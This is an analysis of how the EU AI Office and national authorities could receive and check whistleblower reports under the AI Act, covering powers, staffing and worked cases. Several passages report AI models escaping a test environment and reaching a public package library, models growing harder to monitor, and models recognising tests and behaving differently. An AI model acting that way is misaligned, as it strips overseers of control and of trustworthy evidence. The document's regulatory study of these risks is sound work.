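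She might also have a reason that isn't on AIWI's list. If the missing tests break the AI Act but no American law, the AI Office can order the lab to run them, but American regulators can't.

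## Can the AI Office act on a technical report?

To act on a technical report, the AI Office has to understand the claim and tie it to a duty in the AI Act. It then needs evidence that does not depend on the insider, a way to test that evidence, and the power to order a remedy. The law gives the Office most of the powers this requires, though fewer for models than for systems. The Office is shorter of staff and time than of legal powers. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have publicly done more than ask companies questions.

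### Powers over models

The Office usually has to start by asking the model provider for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the technical documentation that every model provider must keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance.

If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board.

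Under the implementing regulation that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, evaluators can ask for access to a model's source code, servers and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and to everything the provider's own employees can open. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps protect whistleblowers, because a provider that saw the evaluators go straight to one test could guess what somebody had told them.

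Under Article 93, the Office can require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the provider's representative in the EU. It can require safeguards against a systemic risk if its own evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern. In the most serious cases, it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. However, Article 93 does not mention compliance with Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate the most capable models. If a provider skipped a test, the Office may have to run the test itself or rely on the threat of a fine.

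Under Article 101, the fine can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The same maximum applies to providers that withhold information or access. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for those breaches, but that figure comes from the rules on AI systems.

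The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. It needs only evidence that suggests a breach at first sight, and can then keep the model off the market while it investigates.

### Powers over systems

The Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the AI systems it supervises, plus some that the European Union added in the Digital Omnibus. It can ask a company for information by "simple request" or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with something incorrect or misleading. It has to answer a request made by formal decision.

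The Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU. Its officials can copy records, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. Some countries require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may ask why the Office suspects a breach but can't demand information from its file, so the Office could describe its suspicion without handing over a whistleblower's report.

The EU's general regulation on market surveillance also lets inspectors obtain a product under a cover identity. An official could open an ordinary account with a lab's chatbot and check part of an insider's claim before the lab knew anyone was looking.

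If the Office finds a breach, it can fine the company and order it to correct the breach. It can also accept commitments from the company, make them binding and close the case. A company that defies an order or refuses an inspection faces daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, or €100 million a day, that is up to €5 million a day.

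| | Models | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and answers | Yes | Yes |
| Technical access | Yes, including weights and internal tools | Yes, with explanations from the company |
| Inspections and questions to staff | No express power | Yes, on premises in the EU |
| Orders to preserve data | No express power | Yes |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
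| Daily penalties | No | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* that the Commission "reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations". As the table shows, the Act expressly provides for such interviews only in investigations of systems. In an investigation of a model, the Office can send the company written questions, which its managers and lawyers will answer.

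The Office might be able to get around this through a lab's own chatbot. If a report gives it reason to suspect that the chatbot, as well as the model, breaches the AI Act, it can inspect the lab's EU offices over the chatbot. Article 75a(8) lets it use what it collects for any purpose of the Act, including enforcing the rules on models. But a lab would probably go to court over an inspection that looked like a pretext, and the evaluation team may work in California, where the Office can't inspect anything.

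### Complaints and whistleblower reports

Article 75a(2) lets the Office use its powers over systems on its own initiative or after a complaint under Article 85. It does not mention whistleblower reports. An anonymous report can hardly count as a complaint, because the European Commission requires people who complain to identify themselves.

The Office can still use a report despite the omission. After reading one, it can act on its own initiative, and it can open a formal investigation whenever it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, whatever the source. This may protect whistleblowers better, since the Office can truthfully tell the company that it started the case itself.

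However, whistleblowers have no formal role in a case they started. If a downstream provider's complaint leads to proceedings against a model provider, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the case without a finding, but it has no such duty to a whistleblower. A national authority that asks the Office to look into a system also has a right to a reply, while whistleblowers have only the voluntary deadlines for feedback.

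### Who would do the work

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. These 72 people are the most likely to handle a technical report, since one team knows the law and the other knows how to test a model.

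The Commission has also proposed 38 additional enforcement posts, which is also the size of the existing safety team. McNeil describes the 38 as a team that the EU was already rolling out in July, but according to Soares, the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if the posts are funded, the Office will need time to recruit people who could earn far more at the companies they would be supervising.

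Other counts of the safety team are close. The Commission gave a figure of 40 in June, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 in July. All of these are small numbers for a team that must also follow the ordinary work of every leading developer.

Pour Demain, one of the groups behind November's open letter, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. Even if all 72 people in the two teams worked only on models, and the 38 new posts were added for the same work, the total would be 110. Many of the people in those teams also work on systems, and the Digital Omnibus has since given the Office more systems to supervise. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be high, but it would have to be far too high for the present staff to be enough.

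The Digital Omnibus says that the Office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but this is without prejudice to the budgetary procedure, so the EU can still decide to pay for fewer people. The Office can at least recover the full cost of a case, including staff time, from a company whose system breaks the rules.

The AI Office can also get help from outside experts. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60, in areas such as cyberattacks, risk assessment and model testing. Most are academics, and they serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time, so they can't replace full-time investigators. But an expert might need only a few days to tell whether an insider's claim makes sense.

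The Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, helps it test and evaluate models. The European Commission says he is known for his work on the safety, verification and control of AI systems. The Office might also turn to the EU's cybersecurity agency for help with reports about cyberattacks. Agence Europe reported in June that Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities had alarmed politicians.

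The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call or a public contract. It has to consider whether they have had contracts with the provider in the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert it thinks is unsuitable. Christoph calls the pool of qualified evaluators thin. The people who know most about testing advanced models often learned by working for or with the labs, so the best person to check a report may have a conflict of interest.

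### An evaluation left out of the documentation

Suppose a test engineer works at a lab whose model counts as one with systemic risk. Before release, the lab gave the model 50 hacking tasks. Under the lab's safety policy, a model that solves 20 or more needs stronger safeguards. The model solved 24 in the first run and 14 in the second. In its safety documentation, the lab mentioned only the second run and concluded that the model was below the threshold. The lab released the model in the EU without the stronger safeguards, and the engineer reported this through the whistleblower tool.

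The Office would first need to find out why the two results differ. The lab may have used different versions of the model, or given it more time in the first run. If a fault in the first run let the model find the answers online, the lab had a good reason to discard that result. The Office could ask the engineer about this through the inbox before it contacted the lab.

The AI Office would then have to identify the duty the lab may have breached. Article 53 requires technical documentation that includes the model's evaluation results. Article 55 requires the lab to evaluate the model and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The omission could breach both, but Article 53 is the simpler basis because the Office can directly order a provider to comply with it.

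Leaving this run out without explanation makes the lab's documentation misleading, because it was a full run of the test on which the lab based its safety decision, and the result went against that decision. This is so even though the Act's wording does not require a lab to document every run, and a lab that runs hundreds of small tests during development can hardly describe them all. If the lab has signed the Code of Practice, the Office can also compare its conduct with the commitments in the Code. A lab that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it meets its duties.

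### Which records to request

The Office needs records that would exist whether or not the engineer had reported anything.

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| An index of all evaluation runs, with dates, model versions and scores | Whether the lab admits that the first run took place |
| The settings used in each run | Whether the model had the same tools and time limits |
| Transcripts of the model's attempts | Whether it really solved 24 tasks or found the answers |
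| Usage records from the lab's computers | Whether a run took place that is missing from the index |
| Drafts of the safety documentation, with comments | Who removed the first run, and what reason they gave |

If the Office asked for "the first run of the hacking evaluation", it could expose the engineer, so it should first ask for an index of evaluations. The index could cover every safety evaluation of any version of the model over the past year, including runs that the lab abandoned, repeated or left out of its documentation, with the reasons. The Office has to state the purpose of the request, but it could truthfully say that it is checking whether the documentation is complete, which would not point to the engineer.

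An index may be only a few pages long, so this approach would not overwhelm a small team. The Office could then choose eight runs from the index, including the one under suspicion, and request the settings and transcripts for all eight. It could also send the first question to several labs at once so that it looked like routine supervision. The lab might still suspect a source if the request arrived a week after the engineer had argued with his manager about the missing run. Mentioning any such argument in his report would help the Office decide when to send the request.

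If the first run is missing from the lab's index, the lab has given the Office incomplete information. That is a separate breach with the same maximum fine, and it may be easier to prove than a breach that depends on what the documentation had to contain. The Office would learn of the gap from the engineer but could prove it with the lab's computer records. If it used the engineer's copy of the results instead, it would have to put that copy in the file, which the lab's outside advisers can read.

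### What a re-run can and cannot establish

If the documents don't settle the matter, the Office could give the model the same 50 tasks again. The Office would have to explain itself more fully this time, because it must state its reasons as well as its purpose when it requests access to a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. It could cite the gaps in the lab's answers as a reason.

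One re-run would prove little, because the same model can score higher or lower by chance. Suppose the model has a 40% chance of solving each task. It would solve 20 on average, but a single run would usually produce a score between 13 and 27. Both of the lab's results fall within that range, so the model may have been equally capable in both runs, and neither result clearly shows whether the model is above or below the threshold.

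Ten re-runs would give an average accurate to within about two tasks. An average of 23 would be good evidence that the model needed the stronger safeguards, while an average of 17 would support the lab's conclusion. An average of 20 would leave the question open, but it would also show that the lab had no good reason to be confident in its conclusion.

The evaluators also have to match the conditions of the original tests, including the tools and time limits. If the lab has updated the model since then, they would need the old version, which the lab may not have kept. The public version may refuse hacking tasks that an internal version would attempt, and some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The Office's right to the weights and internal tools helps with most of these problems if the evaluators know what to ask for.

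Re-runs cannot show whether the first run took place or why the lab left it out; only records and people's accounts can. Even if the average were 17, the lab might still have breached the Act by leaving an unfavourable result out of its documentation. If the average were 23, the lab could say it had made an honest mistake, which would not excuse negligence but could reduce the fine.

### Where the case could stall

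The engineer's report could stall before anyone contacts the lab, because the three people who receive reports have to find a colleague who understands hacking evaluations and has time to look at it. A clear report would help, particularly one that gives the scores, the threshold and the location of the records.

The Office also has no express power to order a model provider to preserve data, and it can't search a server room in California. A lab would risk a fine if it deleted the transcripts after receiving a request, but might not if it had routinely deleted them a month earlier.

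The lab may also have replaced the model by the time the Office acts. The Office has to wait for answers, consult the AI Board, arrange access and test the model. If it wants to impose a fine, it must then send preliminary findings and give the lab at least 21 days to reply. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in an interview with Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers can say they have shut a model down and are using a different one. The Office could still fine the lab for the old model, but an order to add safeguards would come too late.

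Finally, the lab might offer to add the safeguards and run better tests on its next model. The Commission can make such commitments binding and declare that no further action is needed. That could be good for the public and much faster than a fine, but the engineer might never get official confirmation that he was right.

### What the Office has done so far

The Office first used its powers over model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had used the powers that week, so the date of 29 August, which also circulates, is too late.

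The Commission sent two sets of requests. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright, mainly because they had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. It asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety, specifically how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release.

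Mätzler reports that the documents were headed "Simple request for information". According to Euractiv, the Commission can send a second request to a company that does not answer, and the company then risks a fine. The August requests therefore seem to have been a fairly mild first step, but the same 72 people now have to read the answers from more than 30 companies.

The Commission went further in its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped models. According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The panel held a special meeting that day on models that escape human control and on how well people can monitor them. Uuk says the Commission also asked both companies in November about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These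 are the right technical questions, but the public can't tell how well the Office can check the answers.

Soares reports that in May, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the AI Act required. The whistleblower tool had been open for six months when the incident happened, so an employee who knew about it could have reported it there.

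The Commission's public statements have been tougher than its actions. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the AI Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. "Fully enforceable" would have been more accurate, as the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation, a recall or a fine under its powers over models.

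### The critics and the Commission's answer

Four months is a short time to investigate a large company, so the lack of fines is not yet a sign of failure. Christoph notes that under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened several cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He thinks these early cases still made companies take the law more seriously. But the team that handled them was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience from competition law.

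In an article that Soares quotes, Uuk writes that requests for information are a necessary first step but not enough on their own to enforce the Act. The November open letter includes claims about evaluation results and computing power among those the EU should be able to check, and the test engineer's case depends on the EU's ability to check them.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk, counted only about 35 people working on enforcement and wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. This would help whistleblowers at those companies, but someone at a smaller provider might wait longer. A good report from a smaller provider could still save the Office from searching for problems there itself.

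Critics also doubt that the Office's powers extend to models a company is still testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on this, because the AI Act focuses on products companies place on the market. The Commission replied that the duties on systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run until its retirement.

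The Act's exemption for testing leaves the question open for a model that never reaches the market. This dispute would not affect the test engineer's case, because his lab had already released its model, but it could decide the case of a colleague who reports an escape by an unreleased model.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, thinks the Office has the powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. Political backing may be the hardest of these to secure, because most of the labs the Office would have to fine are American. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened to retaliate.

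## Who receives reports at national level, and can they check them?

Most AI systems fall outside the AI Office's remit, so most reports about them should go to a national body. Two EU laws require member states to appoint such bodies, and a country may appoint different ones under each law.

Article 70 of the AI Act requires each member state to have at least one market surveillance authority, which can investigate AI systems and order corrections. Article 11 of the Whistleblower Directive requires member states to designate external reporting authorities, which must receive insiders' reports in confidence and follow them up. Some bodies do both jobs. For example, a financial supervisor may already take whistleblower reports about banks and now also supervise the AI that banks use. Elsewhere, a general whistleblowing office receives the report and has to pass it to the AI authority.

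An office worker might want to report her employer for using emotion recognition on staff during video calls. The market surveillance authority can stop this, but its website may offer only an ordinary complaint form, with no secure inbox and no staff trained to keep her name from her employer. The Directive protects external reports made through the channels it requires, so she might also lose her protection against dismissal if she uses the ordinary form.

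A general whistleblowing office avoids that problem but takes time to pass the report on. The Directive requires the office to pass it on securely and within a "reasonable time", and to tell the whistleblower, but sets no number of days. The office's staff may also handle reports on subjects from food safety to public contracts, and may not see why a technical detail matters. The office worker can help by starting with a few plain sentences on what the software is called, what it does and which ban it breaches, and putting the technical details in an attachment.

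Each extra office also means more people who could identify her. But the national rules on confidentiality are binding, unlike the AI Office's promises.

### How many countries have named their AI authorities?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. By early December 2026, at least ten of the 27 had done so. This figure builds on a Future of Life Institute count from 17 June 2026, which checked whether each country had both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority (the body that approves the organisations that certify AI systems).

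| Status on 17 June 2026 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Both kinds of authority named (9) | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
| A bill, an announcement or only one authority (12) | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| No authority named (6) | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

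Germany passed its law in July, bringing the total to ten. The number may be higher by now, because the lower house of Poland's parliament approved a bill in June and Greece expected to publish one that month.

The Commission keeps its own list, but it covers only single points of contact, the one authority in each country that deals with the Commission and the other member states. The European Parliamentary Research Service found eight names on it in March. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* page still listed eight in April, three of them awaiting a final national decision. The list left out Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, all of which the Institute counts as complete, so it is probably some months out of date.

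*Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counted 72 bodies in September across the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, including 41 market surveillance authorities. Two of the 30 countries (about 7%) still had no defined structure. The paper's database can't show how many countries are ready, because it seems to include some bodies that governments expect to appoint. It lists Austria and Belgium among the countries with a central authority, although neither had appointed one by June.

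Even a country with a law may have gaps. The Institute counts Denmark as complete because a law in force since August 2025 names the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the courts' administration. But B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported on 6 August 2026 that Denmark had not named a national supervisor and that Danes had nowhere to complain. Both accounts may be right if the 2025 law covers only the rules that applied at the time, such as the bans, and not the transparency duties that began in August 2026.

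An insider in a country without an AI authority can still report to its whistleblowing office and should get the Directive's protection, but that office may have no authority to pass the report to. The emotion software could easily break data protection law too. If it does, the office worker would do better to report it to the data protection authority, which has powers of its own. The Commission can take a member state to court for missing the deadline, but that would be far too slow to help her.

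In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union gave the delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

### Germany

Germany was almost a year late. Bundesnetzagentur (2026), the federal agency that regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, announced on 29 July that it had become the country's main market surveillance authority for AI, its single point of contact and its central complaints point. Germany calls its approach "hybrid", because existing regulators keep the sectors they already know. Under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the right AI authority depends on who uses the system and what for:

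| What the report concerns | German AI authority |
|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at an ordinary private employer | Bundesnetzagentur |
| A bank's credit scorer | BaFin, the financial supervisor |
| A medical device or a toy | The authority that already inspects such products |
| High-risk systems for the federal police, asylum decisions or federal courts | An independent chamber of three inside the Bundesnetzagentur |
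| A system used by a city council or a state school | An authority chosen by the federal state |
| A broadcaster's AI for journalism or advertising | An authority chosen by the federal state |
| A federal tax authority's system for administering taxes | Bundesnetzagentur, if the finance ministry agrees |

The arrangement for taxes is weak. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects a breach, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can use its enforcement powers. If it doesn't get that agreement by the deadline it sets, the ministry takes over the case. So if a tax official reports an unlawful system, the ministry responsible for the tax administration could end up deciding whether to act. German authorities also can't fine public bodies under the Act.

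The same law added breaches of the AI Act to Germany's whistleblower law, so German protection for people who report these breaches began on 29 July, four days before the EU's start date.

Most private-sector whistleblowers can report to the federal external reporting office, the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes. It sits within the Federal Office of Justice but works independently of it. The reporting office does not inspect AI systems, so it would have to refer the office worker's report to the Bundesnetzagentur.

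A whistleblower should still go to the reporting office first. The Bundesnetzagentur accepts complaints about AI from anyone, but it does not appear to be one of the external reporting offices under the whistleblower law. The German rules on AI complaints require it to tell complainants which authority has their complaint, but not to keep their names from their employers. A sectoral authority that handles a complaint itself must also send the Bundesnetzagentur a copy, and the authorities may exchange personal data where their work strictly requires it.

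A bank employee has a simpler choice, because BaFin is both an external reporting office and the AI authority for banks. If the data scientist whose bank scores certain districts too low reports there, BaFin need not pass the report to another authority. BaFin also accepts anonymous reports. The federal office should process anonymous reports too, although German law does not require it to provide a channel designed for them.

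People who don't know which office to report to can ask the Externe Meldestelle des Bundes. Its head, Bettina Häussermann, describes advising potential whistleblowers as an increasingly important part of its work.

There are no useful figures yet on how many AI reports the office receives. *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes* (2025) covers the office's first eighteen months, to December 2024, before the AI Act became part of the whistleblower law. The 2026 annual figures will be the first that could include AI Act reports. The independent chamber must report to the German parliament on its work by 31 March 2027.

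### Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain

The next table compares Germany with four countries that divide the work differently. The Dutch entry is based partly on a draft law from April 2026. Spain had named its main AI authority by June but had not finished its legislation.

| Country | AI authority | Main whistleblowing authority | Where an insider should usually file | Anonymous reports |
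|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Bundesnetzagentur, with others by sector | Federal external reporting office; BaFin for finance | The federal office, or BaFin | Accepted |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Protected Disclosures Commissioner, and many sectoral regulators | The sector's regulator if it takes such reports, otherwise the Commissioner | At the recipient's discretion |
| Italy | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | National Anti-Corruption Authority (ANAC) | ANAC | Accepted if detailed, but treated as ordinary tips |
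| Netherlands | Ten sectoral authorities, under the draft law | Whistleblowers Authority, and several regulators | The sector's regulator if it takes such reports, otherwise the Whistleblowers Authority | Depends on the authority |
| Spain | Spanish AI supervisory agency (AESIA), with others by sector | Independent Whistleblower Protection Authority, and some regional offices | The national or regional whistleblowing authority | Accepted |

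Ireland matters more than its size suggests because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Euronews (2025) reported in September that the Irish government considered itself among the few that were fully ready. Ireland has fifteen authorities, so an insider could easily choose the wrong one. The Protected Disclosures Commissioner can help, because its main job is to find the right regulator for a report. It investigates cases itself only as a last resort. According to the Future of Life Institute, a new National AI Office was due to take over coordination from the enterprise minister in August 2026.

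In Italy, the report about emotion recognition would go to the anti-corruption authority, ANAC, which would presumably pass it to a cybersecurity agency. Neither specialises in how employers treat their staff, but ANAC has long experience of protecting whistleblowers. An anonymous report to ANAC has a better chance of being followed up if it gives dates, names and documents.

The Netherlands comes closest to having one body that both receives reports and investigates them. Its data protection authority, financial markets authority and central bank can all receive whistleblower reports, and the draft law would also make each of them an AI authority. The data protection authority would also share the coordinating role, so the office worker could report to an organisation that protects her identity, understands biometric data and can investigate. Cabas Arráiz lists the Netherlands as a centralised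 country, which fits poorly with the draft law's ten authorities.

Spain created a specialist AI agency in 2023, earlier than most countries, but its whistleblowing authority is a separate body. An insider who wants both a reader with technical expertise and the full protection of the whistleblower law will therefore probably depend on one body passing the report to the other.

As in Germany, these whistleblowing bodies have not yet published annual figures recent enough to show the effect of the AI Act's whistleblower protection.

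### When a national authority finds that the case belongs to the AI Office

If a national authority receives a report about a lab's own chatbot, it can ask the AI Office to act. Article 75(2a), which the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act, governs these requests. The authority must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach. It has to name the company, describe the facts, identify the rules the company may have broken and explain why it suspects a breach. The AI Office then has four months to say that it intends to use its powers or explain why it won't.

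The request has to go through the country's single point of contact. In Germany this adds no step, because the Bundesnetzagentur is both the authority making the request and the contact. In Ireland it could mean another handover. A country that has not named a contact has nobody to send the request through.

A single anonymous report may not amount to well-founded and sufficient reasons. An authority can check the simplest claims itself, for instance by opening the chatbot to see whether it tells users they are talking to a machine. If the claim concerns something inside the lab, the authority may have to ask the whistleblower for documents first. Under Article 75a(2), an authority needs only "reason to suspect" a breach to ask the Office to assess the matter. But that paragraph sets no deadline for a reply, and the Office could argue that the four months apply only to requests that meet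 the stricter test.

Article 75(2a) covers only AI systems, so if an engineer tells a national authority that her lab skipped an evaluation of its model, the authority has to use Article 88(2), which also has no deadline. She therefore has even more reason to go straight to the AI Office than someone with evidence about a chatbot does.

The Office replies to the single point of contact, not to the whistleblower. If it takes up the case, it must periodically report major developments and the outcome, leaving out confidential information. The whistleblower hears of these only if the national bodies pass them on.

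It is also unclear whether the Office's confidentiality promises cover people who did not use its tool. The safest course is to tell the authority that first receives the report which details it must not pass on.

### How much time a wrong address can cost

The developer who knows that an AI lab has removed the notice from its chatbot should write to the AI Office. Suppose the developer works in Berlin, has never heard of the Office's tool and reports to Germany's federal external reporting office on 1 March 2027. The case might go like this:

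| Date | What happens | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2027 | The reporting office confirms receipt | Seven days, under the Directive |
| 1 April 2027 | It passes the report to the Bundesnetzagentur | "Reasonable time"; one month assumed |
| 14 May 2027 | The Bundesnetzagentur sends its request to the AI Office | None; six weeks assumed |
| 14 September 2027 | The AI Office says whether it intends to act | Four months, under the AI Act |

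The developer has waited six and a half months to learn whether anyone plans to investigate the chatbot. If the same report had gone through the AI Office's tool, it would have reached the right authority on the first day, and the Office would have confirmed its competence by 19 March.

It could take longer, because an authority may treat the Directive's three-month limit for feedback as its deadline for the whole task. If the reporting office and the Bundesnetzagentur each took three months, the AI Office's answer would not be due until January 2028, more than ten months after the report. By then the lab might have put the notice back, withdrawn the chatbot or replaced it.

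Most of this delay is avoidable. The reporting office could tell the developer about the AI Office's tool in its first message, and the developer could file there the same day. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, already describes both of the AI Office's tools on its website and links to them. The other national authorities could do the same with very little effort.

The developer does not need to withdraw the first report, which is useful as dated evidence and went through a channel that German law recognises. But each office should know that the other has received a report. Otherwise, both might contact the lab and make its managers wonder who made the reports.

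### What national authorities can inspect

As the European Commission says, market surveillance authorities can monitor AI systems remotely and look at a provider's documentation, data sets and source code. Article 74(12) of the AI Act gives them full access to the documentation of a high-risk system and to the data used to train, validate and test it. Under Article 74(13), however, they can see the source code only if they need it to check whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after tests based on the data and documentation have failed to settle the question.

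These powers are of little use today because the main high-risk duties do not begin until December 2027. For the bans and the transparency duties, authorities have to rely on general market surveillance law, which gives them the same basic powers that the AI Office has over systems, such as demanding documents and visiting premises. German authorities can also inspect a system remotely through its software interface and hire outsiders for technical help.

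That should be enough for the office worker's case. An inspector needs to see whether the software was switched on, what it displayed to managers and whether it used people's faces. The supplier's manual, the employer's settings and a short demonstration would probably answer these questions without anyone having to read the code. The employer's best defence would be a safety or medical purpose, and internal emails could show whether that was the real reason.

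Claims about discrimination are harder to check. Suppose a data analyst reports in 2028 that a new recruitment tool recommends women less often than equally qualified men. The firm that sells the tool has tested it on 100 men and 100 women with similar qualifications. The tool recommended 40 of the men and 30 of the women, and the firm attributed the gap to chance.

The firm could be right. With groups this small, a gap of at least ten percentage points would appear in roughly one test in seven even if the tool treated men and women alike. But if the authority used its access to the firm's data to run the tool on 10,000 comparable applications, half from each sex, and found the same gap, chance would be practically ruled out. A competent statistician could do this in a few days. The hard part would be making sure the two groups had similar qualifications. The analyst could help a great deal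 by explaining which fields in the data record experience and which the firm knows to be unreliable.

The authority may be unable to finish its investigation if the firm built its tool on a lab's general-purpose model. The firm might not know why the model ranks certain applications higher, and the national authority has no powers over the model. Under Article 75(3), an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system without information about the underlying model can ask the AI Office for it. The Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This is much faster than a request under Article 75(2a), but the Office can only pass on what it has or can get from the lab.

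### Who would do the checking

Article 70(3) of the AI Act requires each country's authorities to have enough permanent employees who between them understand AI technology, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. An authority with two or three people could hardly meet that requirement.

Germany has published the most useful figures. In the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill it sent to parliament in March, the government estimated how many posts its federal bodies would need:

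| Federal body | Planned posts |
|---|---|
| Bundesnetzagentur, specialist work | 33.2 |
| Bundesnetzagentur, support functions | 9.8 |
| Federal cybersecurity office | 13 |
| Central office for information technology in the security sector | 8 |
| Federal institute for occupational safety | 5 |

These 69 posts are an estimate of what the work requires, and the government left the details to later budgets, so the number of staff in place in December 2026 may be much lower. BaFin, the data protection commissioner and the federal states also need staff. The government put the total cost to German public bodies at about €49 million a year, including €33 million for the states and municipalities. Someone who reports a city council's AI system will depend on how much of that money the states spend.

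The Bundesnetzagentur's 33 specialist posts are close in number to the 36 people Stan counted in the AI Office's evaluation unit in July, but the staff who fill them would have to do many more kinds of work. Besides investigating whistleblower reports, the agency will supervise AI in workplaces, schools and critical infrastructure, handle complaints from the whole country, advise small companies and run a testing environment for new products.

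Germany is the EU's largest country, so most others will probably have fewer specialists. Spreading the work over many authorities makes the problem worse. If Ireland had as many specialists as the Bundesnetzagentur plans and divided them equally among its 15 authorities, each would have about two. The authorities would know their own sectors well, which helps in judging whether a medical device is safe, but they might never have tested an AI system.

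Germany tries to solve this with a central competence centre at the Bundesnetzagentur, which supports the other authorities in complex cases when they ask and can bring in outside experts. A state authority with one AI specialist could get help with the recruitment tool's data if the specialist recognises the need for it. The centre could be the most useful part of the German law for whistleblowers, and smaller countries could copy it without creating a new agency.

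Member states can also get some help from the EU. Under Article 69, they can call on the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose 60 experts also advise the AI Office. They may have to pay for this, but since the Digital Omnibus they pay the same rates as the Commission. Article 84 requires the Commission to designate at least one EU testing facility that can give national authorities independent technical advice. It is unclear whether any such facility is ready to take cases. Both the panel and a testing facility would be more useful for a difficult case that can wait a few weeks than for the first reading of a report, when someone must decide whether an insider's claim is worth pursuing.

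Governments must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have enough money and staff, and the next reports are due in August 2027. Germany has promised to review its new system by late January 2028, about eight weeks after the duties for recruitment and credit-scoring tools begin. But German law does not require the government to consider the authorities' views on their resources until a second review, due by July 2029.
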